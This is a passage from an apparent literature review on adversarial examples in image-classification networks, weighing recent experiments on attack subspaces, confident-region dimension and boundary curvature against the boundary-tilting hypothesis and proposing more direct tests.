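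Several recent experiments show that attacks concentrate in a subspace, but they define that subspace by the network's weights rather than by the variance of the data. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes a subspace directly from the parameters of a trained MNIST network. Removing the part of each perturbation in that subspace reduced the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, compared with 25.4% for a random subspace of the same dimension. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that attacks on highly compressible networks align with a few strong singular directions of the model, while attacks on an ordinary network spread over many. A strong direction of the weights may have high or low variance in the data, so neither result shows whether attacks on neural networks favor low-variance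 directions.

The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) is some evidence that neural networks are sensitive along high-variance directions. It uses the variance of clean images at each frequency to choose where its search begins, and confines its perturbations to low frequencies. This fits Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' earlier measurements on MNIST and ImageNet, but an efficient starting direction is not necessarily the direction of the shortest perturbation.

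In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the whole region of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this region by changing random noise images until the network reached that confidence. They then measured the region's dimension with the same formula as the effective dimension d₂ used earlier for support vector proliferation. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. The regions therefore extend along nearly every direction, including those in which real images hardly vary. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

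Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large region must lie close to every image. In their simplified model, where the region is an ellipsoid, the typical distance from a random point falls from about 22 to about 7 as the ellipsoid grows to full dimension. But the attacks in their robustness tests are at most 1.7 long, so dimension alone doesn't explain why they succeed. The high dimension also comes partly from the sampling, since random noise fills almost every dimension before the search begins. The experiment shows that a confident region lies near almost any noise image, but it doesn't identify the directions in which real images are closest to the boundary.

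A linear approximation of a network's decision boundary is less accurate where the boundary curves. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks curve more within the subspaces where they come closest to an image than within random subspaces, and that adversarial training made the boundaries flatter. A local linear approximation is therefore better for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, but boundary tilting is meant to explain the sensitivity of ordinary networks.

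None of these recent experiments measures how much of the shortest perturbation lies along the low-variance principal components of the training images. That measurement would directly test boundary tilting. Separating overfitting from signal would also require varying the amount of data and the regularisation.

These network experiments give even less support to the linear prediction about n close to p. Lei and colleagues varied the number of training images, but even 50,000 images are far fewer than the roughly 11 million parameters of their ResNet-18 networks. They also removed images instead of moving them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues moved training points, but they used heavily overparameterised networks and did not vary the ratio of points to parameters. A direct test would train networks at many ratios, move a few images by a fixed small distance, retrain, and compare the change in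 predictions with the change from a new random seed alone.
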